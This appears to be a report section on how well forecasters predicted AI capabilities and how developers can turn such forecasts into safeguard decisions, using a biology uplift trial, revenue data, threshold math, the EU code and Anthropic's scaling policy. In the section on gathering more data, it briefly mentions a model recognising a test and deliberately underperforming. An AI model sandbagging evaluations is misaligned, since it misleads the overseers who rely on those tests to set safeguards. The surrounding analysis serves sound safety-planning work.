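High scores on written biology tests don't show that a model can help a beginner in a real laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, tested whether forecasters could predict how much models would help beginners there. The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus mid-2025 language models, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. Before seeing the results, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted what share of each group would complete all three tasks.

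| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected language models to help a great deal, but the trial found no significant benefit. This error was in the opposite direction from the one on the virology test. The superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

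The actual percentages correspond to about five successes among the 76 people with only the internet and four among the 77 with language models. These counts are low enough to reject the predictions for the group with language models. Even if the true rate there were 16%, as the superforecasters expected, a group of 77 would have four or fewer successes less than 1% of the time. But the counts don't rule out the internet-only predictions of 8% and 12%, and they are too small to measure uplift. The forecasts implied that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25 (27% divided by 12%), while the observed ratio was 0.8. A rough 95% interval for the true ratio runs from 0.2 to 2.8, which includes 2.25.

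Requiring success on all three tasks may have made the forecasts harder. If a novice had a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would be 6%. Raising the chance at each task to 50% would increase this only to 12.5%. To reach the predicted 27%, novices would need a chance of about 65% at each task. A forecaster who expects a good assistant to help a lot at every stage can easily overestimate the combined result.

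The two biology studies are consistent because models could already answer troubleshooting questions as well as top virologists, but novices still had to ask the right questions and do the work by hand. A forecaster who corrected for the error in the first study by raising every biology forecast would have made the error in the second worse.

After learning the result, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second survey. Their median prediction for the group with language models was now 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters put almost all the weight on one narrow result, which came from four successes with models that were soon out of date. Their predictions may turn out to be right, but by the standards of the weight formula they adjusted a lot in response to a small sample. The middle half of forecasters predicted between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, even though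 the trial is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

### Real-world effects

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. The AI Digest respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and 0.6% did.

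An outdated starting figure explains part of the revenue error. The survey gave respondents a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline. Applying the same growth to the correct figure would have given $21.8 billion and removed about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold in a year.

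Superforecasters also underestimated AI revenue in 2026. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the total was already $100 billion by July, according to Todd. However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

The overestimates in the Metaculus tournament may be weak evidence about AI's practical impact, since a forecaster can be right about AI and still get some of the questions wrong. Prieto points out that one measure of computing power covered supercomputers used mainly for scientific simulations, and that the number of new papers in a six-month period can depend on conference deadlines.

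### What could explain the errors

The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 broke the earlier trend, and forecasters in 2022 could hardly have been expected to predict when that would happen. But it can't explain why people underestimated benchmark results in Steinhardt's contest or the Metaculus tournament, which ended before then. It is also a poor excuse for the expert panel in spring 2026, because forecasters by then had seen more than a year of faster growth.

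Lack of knowledge about AI probably contributed. Experts did better than superforecasters on the 2022 AI questions, and the machine learning researchers in Steinhardt's contest improved while the superforecasters didn't. But knowing about AI didn't always prevent errors. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a writer who works at METR says their January 2026 forecasts already seemed much too conservative a month later. Knowing the subject that AI is tested on seems to help even less. Biologists predicted that the virology milestone would come years later than it did, and virologists made the worst forecasts of the laboratory trial's results.

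Relying too little on trends explains some of the forecasters' errors better than others. The clearest case is the 2026 time horizon, where the recent trend gave about 6 hours and the median expert expected 3.4. On Cybench, the statistical trend was only 4 points above the median respondent's forecast, so following it would have removed a fifth of the 20-point error. Extrapolating from Cybench's own earlier scores might have helped more, but with few earlier models, the result would have depended heavily on the starting date.

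Forecasters may also have used reference classes that were too broad. A superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an olympiad gold medal might have been thinking about how rarely any technology passes a famous test within three years, but she might just as well have known little about recent progress in AI mathematics. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations. They also can't show whether a forecaster chose a slow historical trend or chose the fast trend and then assumed it would stop.

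Forecasters did not underestimate everything about AI, so raising every forecast by the same amount would be a mistake. Raising superforecasters' predictions of benchmark scores is reasonable because several studies found that they were too low, but the AI Digest's respondents needed a much smaller correction. Forecasters overestimated how much practical help AI would give novices, though the only direct evidence for this is a single trial.

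### Which base rates did forecasters use?

None of these studies breaks down accuracy by the base rate each forecaster started from. The AI Digest's written reasons come closest, but few respondents gave any, and many were vague. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to revenue for the whole year. The other 22 said things like "extrapolate previous trends" without naming the trend.

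The expert panel has much more material, with 1.7 million words of explanation from its first three surveys, including more than 600,000 from experts and superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues use these explanations to study why people expect fast or slow progress. Researchers could also record whether each explanation cites a general trend, a few similar models or neither, and compare the forecasts' accuracy once the outcomes are known. Karvetski and colleagues' program could not do this because it doesn't separate broad classes from narrow ones.

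Even then, better forecasters might prefer one kind of evidence. An experiment could avoid this by randomly assigning people to see the broad trend, three close analogues, or both. The panel already shows participants past figures, so it would only need to vary which ones they see. The experiment would still need many questions about different skills, because hundreds of forecasts of the same cyber test would be scored against a single outcome.

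## Turning the forecast into a safety decision

A forecaster scored on accuracy loses as much by guessing too high as by guessing too low, but a developer preparing safeguards has more to lose by guessing too low. If its new model turns out weaker than expected, the developer has wasted money and perhaps delayed a release. If the model turns out stronger, the developer may release one that can break into company networks before adequate protection is ready. The best estimate is therefore usually too low to plan safeguards around.

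### Which figure to plan for

Suppose the developer has to choose a level of capability to prepare for. Let M be the cost of each doubling by which it underestimates the model, and W the cost of each doubling by which it overestimates. If the model has a chance p of exceeding the planned level, raising the plan slightly saves M with probability p and wastes W with probability 1 − p. Raising it is worthwhile until pM equals (1 − p)W. At that point, the chance that the model falls at or below the planned level is

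M / (M + W)

If underestimating the model's capability is nine times as bad as overestimating it, the developer should plan for the 90th percentile of the forecast, because 9/(9 + 1) = 9/10. The model has only a 10% chance of exceeding that level. If the two errors are equally bad, the developer should plan for the 50th percentile, which is the best estimate when the forecast is a bell curve.

In the doublings example, three cyber analogues averaged 2 doublings above the broad trend, and shrinkage gave a pooled forecast of 1.14 doublings above it, with a standard deviation of 1.64. The 90th percentile is 1.14 + 1.28 × 1.64, or 3.24 doublings. If the trend gives a horizon of 10 hours, the best estimate is 22 hours, but the developer should prepare for a model at the 90th percentile, with a horizon of 94 hours.

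### The chance of crossing a threshold

Many safety decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to add a set of safeguards. Let M be the loss from missing a danger and W the loss from a false alarm. Adding the safeguards is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above W/(M + W), which is 10% when M is nine times W.

Suppose the model becomes dangerous at 3 doublings above the broad trend, or 80 hours. The three forecasts give very different chances of crossing that threshold.

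| Forecast | Best estimate | Standard deviation | Chance of crossing | Safeguards worthwhile if a miss costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad trend alone | 0 | 1.80 | 5% | 20 times a false alarm |
| Pooled | +1.14 | 1.64 | 13% | 7 times a false alarm |
| Analogues alone | +2 | 1.73 | 28% | 2.5 times a false alarm |

Each standard deviation combines the within-class variation of 1.5 doublings with the uncertainty about the class average. That uncertainty is 1 doubling for the trend, 0.65 for the pooled forecast and 0.87 for the analogues.

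If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the pooled forecast and the analogues both justify the safeguards, but the trend alone doesn't. The choice of reference class affects the decision only when a miss is between about 2.5 and 20 times as bad. A developer that considers a miss 50 times as bad should add the safeguards whichever forecast it believes.

A bell curve may understate these chances, because the forecaster has estimated the standard deviations from few results and because trends sometimes break. A Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same scale gives 8%, 15% and 29%. The shape of the curve matters more for extreme capabilities. For a threshold 5 doublings above the trend, the pooled chance is 0.9% with a bell curve but 3% with the t distribution. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are worthwhile when the chance is above about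 2%, so the decision depends on the shape of the tail, which forecasters can't estimate from a handful of models.

### How much caution, and where to put it

A more cautious approach is to add safeguards after any credible warning from a narrow class. Some developers have come close to this. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, bases a rule on three models whose developers took this precaution: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. If a new model scores similarly to these on biology benchmarks, the developer treats it as equally risky unless other evidence, such as a laboratory trial, indicates otherwise.

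The argument for such a rule is that some mistakes leave no chance to learn. Stelling and colleagues point out that industries such as aviation improved gradually after accidents, while some harms from AI could be irreversible or global. They want thresholds to include safety margins, since dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

Its drawback is that it can produce many false alarms. Suppose a developer adds safeguards whenever at least one of three analogues is above the danger threshold. In the doublings example the highest analogue is at +3.5, so the developer would add them. With a τ of 1 and a σ of 1.5, the rule would trigger safeguards for about one narrow class in eight, and about seven in eight of those alarms would be false. A developer watching ten unrelated skills would have a 74% chance of at least one alarm each time it released a model.

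At a ratio of nine to one, the rule is still defensible, because a one-in-eight chance of danger is above 10%. But staff who see that most alarms are false may stop taking them seriously, and Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. In the laboratory trial, mid-2025 models gave novices no significant benefit. This suggests that some of the 2025 precautions may have been unnecessary, although the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate.

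Caution can also enter a forecast unnoticed. Suppose the forecaster, to be safe, reports her 90th percentile of +3.24 doublings as her best estimate. A safety committee that doesn't know this adds its own margin by planning for the 90th percentile of a forecast centered on that number, which is +5.34 doublings, or about 400 hours. The committee thinks the model has a 10% chance of exceeding its plan, but the real chance is about 0.5%. Nobody decided that underestimating is about 190 times as bad as overestimating, but the plan makes sense only if it is.

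The remedy is to state the probability and the costs separately. The forecaster reports 13%, and the people responsible for the decision set the cost ratio. Anyone who thinks 13% is too high then has to dispute the analogues or τ, and anyone who thinks the 10% trigger is too low has to dispute the costs. People can also check the forecaster's probabilities against later results, which they couldn't do if she had raised them by an unknown amount.

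Stelling and colleagues give a related reason for companies to state how much risk they accept. A company that states no limit still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily tell if the company later relaxes it.

The ratio of a miss's harm to a false alarm's is itself a guess, and a developer may guess too low because other people would bear most of the harm from a miss. But the decision seldom depends on the exact ratio. In the example, people who trust the pooled forecast only have to agree on whether a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm.

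### When to gather more data

More analogues would narrow the pooled forecast only slightly, but a test of the new model can narrow it a lot. Suppose a small test measures the model's horizon with a standard error of 0.7 doublings. The shrinkage formula gives the test a weight of

1.64² / (1.64² + 0.7²) = 0.85

so the broad trend and the three analogues together keep only 0.15. The standard deviation for the new model falls from 1.64 to 0.64 doublings, whereas a fourth analogue would lower it only to 1.62.

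The same test run on an early checkpoint can also outweigh both reference classes. If the forecaster can predict the gain from the remaining training with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings, the checkpoint result gets a weight of 0.70 and leaves the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.89 doublings.

The developer can decide whether a test is worth its cost by comparing the expected cost of mistakes with and without it. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cost 1 and failing to add needed ones costs 9. With only the pooled forecast, the developer adds the safeguards and has an 87% chance of not needing them, so the expected cost is 0.87. If it runs the small test first and adds safeguards only when the updated chance of danger is above 10%, the expected cost falls to about 0.19. The test is therefore worth up to about two-thirds of the cost of the safeguards. A fourth analogue is worth only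 about 3% of that cost, because it would change the decision only if it scored at least 0.2 doublings below the trend.

These figures assume that the developer can wait for the test result. If the safeguards take months to build, it has to start building them based on the forecast. The figures also assume that the test is as likely to overstate the model's ability as to understate it. Poor elicitation, or a model that recognises the test and underperforms, would lower the score, so a low score on a quick test is less reassuring than the figures imply.

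Trials of biological uplift take much longer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift from benchmark scores and reserving human trials for spot checks and for new model versions whose predicted uplift exceeds a preset threshold. They would use different benchmarks for different dangers, such as biology exams for biological risk and programming tests for cyber risk.

The preset threshold should be lower than the dangerous level of uplift, because a version predicted to fall just short of that level is nearly as likely to be dangerous as one predicted to fall just above it. A trial is also most likely to change the decision in such close cases.

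Because missing a real uplift is worse than a false alarm, Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, for example a fivefold one. If 5% of novices succeed unaided, detecting a rise to 25% takes about 76 people in each group, roughly the size of the laboratory trial. Detecting a rise to 10% takes about 700 in each group. A trial of affordable size can rule out a huge effect, but a finding of "no significant difference" is only weak evidence against a moderate one. For claims of safety, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a stricter test, in which researchers must show that the effect lies within limits set in advance.

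### Forecasts in the EU's code

Some developers now have to make forecasts like these under an EU code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's safety and security commitments. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

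A developer that signs the chapter agrees to define measurable risk tiers. For each of these risks, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts or work with other developers. The developer must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. This commitment doesn't specify a reference class, so a developer could use the broad trend, the analogues or a combination.

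The code also requires a developer to take appropriate measures before proceeding if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. Its safety margins must account for possible errors in the assessment. The code's examples include poor elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments, which a developer can know only if it has recorded its forecasts and checked them. Signatories also agree to run lighter tests at set points during development, which can supply the early evidence that outweighs both reference classes.

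METR's example framework has a form for timeline estimates, with blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the justification, the assumptions and the uncertainties. The doublings example can supply the percentiles if the trend doubles every 4.7 months and the developer's later models stay the same distance from it as the new one. The 10th percentile for crossing 80 hours is then the new model's release, and the 50th and 90th are about 9 and 19 months after that release. The range should be wider, because the doubling time is also uncertain.

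Estimates like this require a measurable threshold. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, reviewed the cyber thresholds in developers' frameworks. They argue that thresholds should be quantitative, so that people know when a model is approaching one, and should rest on more than capability tests. One of the few thresholds with numbers, from the AI company Magic, includes cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown flaws at least tenfold. METR's example framework sets its cyber threshold at 50% success on challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. That is a 50% time horizon of eight hours, so a forecast in doublings of the time horizon converts directly into a probability of crossing the threshold.

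### A threshold met by expectation

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a forecast alone can be enough to meet the threshold for AI that automates research and development. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, or two years' normal progress in one. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

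In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met this threshold. As Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the filing was about the company's expected pace.

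Including expectations lets a company act before the evidence is complete. Benchmark results come after the research that produced them, and Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. If that estimate was as uncertain as the later one from Anthropic's capability index, which had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the true factor had almost an even chance of being above 2, even though the best estimate was below it. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

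Outsiders can't later score the November forecast in the same way, because it has no published probability or date. According to Zinner, Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR estimated the acceleration at about twofold and said Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing some evidence, including forecasts for future models.

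Meeting a capability threshold also triggers less automatically than it once did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy linked each capability level to the safeguards required to keep risk acceptable. In the current version, Anthropic plans measures such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for threats. But it describes its safety roadmap as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments, and it doesn't promise to act alone on the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

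### A template for recording the forecast

METR's form has no separate entries for the comparison classes, their weights or the eventual result. A developer needs all of these to learn from its forecasts. The template here uses the doublings example, with an invented result.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Cyber time horizon at 50% success, with a fixed budget and safeguards off |
| Danger threshold | 80 hours, or 3 doublings above the trend |
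| Broad class | All frontier models, by release date; the trend gives 10 hours |
| Narrow class | Last three models tested on similar attacks, averaging +2 doublings |
| Assumed variation | τ = 1 and σ = 1.5, with reasons |
| Weights | 0.57 on the analogues, 0.43 on the trend |
| Forecast | 22 hours, with an 80% interval of 5 to 94 hours |
| Chance of crossing | 13% |
| Costs and who set them | A miss costs nine times a false alarm (safety committee) |
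| Decision | Add safeguards, because 13% is above 10% |
| Next evidence | Small test of the release candidate |
| Result | 57 hours, or +2.5 doublings |
| Score | Pooled forecast 1.4 doublings too low; result inside the interval; squared error of the 13% probability 0.02 |
| Error of each class alone | Trend 2.5 doublings too low; analogues 0.5 too low |

The forecaster should fill in every row down to the next evidence before anyone tests the model. In this case the model stayed below the threshold, but a 13% chance of danger still justified the safeguards at the stated costs. The forecast from the analogues alone came closest, but one result is too little evidence to change the weights. The forecaster should keep the last row for every forecast, including those for harmless skills, because the errors recorded there will eventually show whether she has been giving the analogues too much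 or too little weight.
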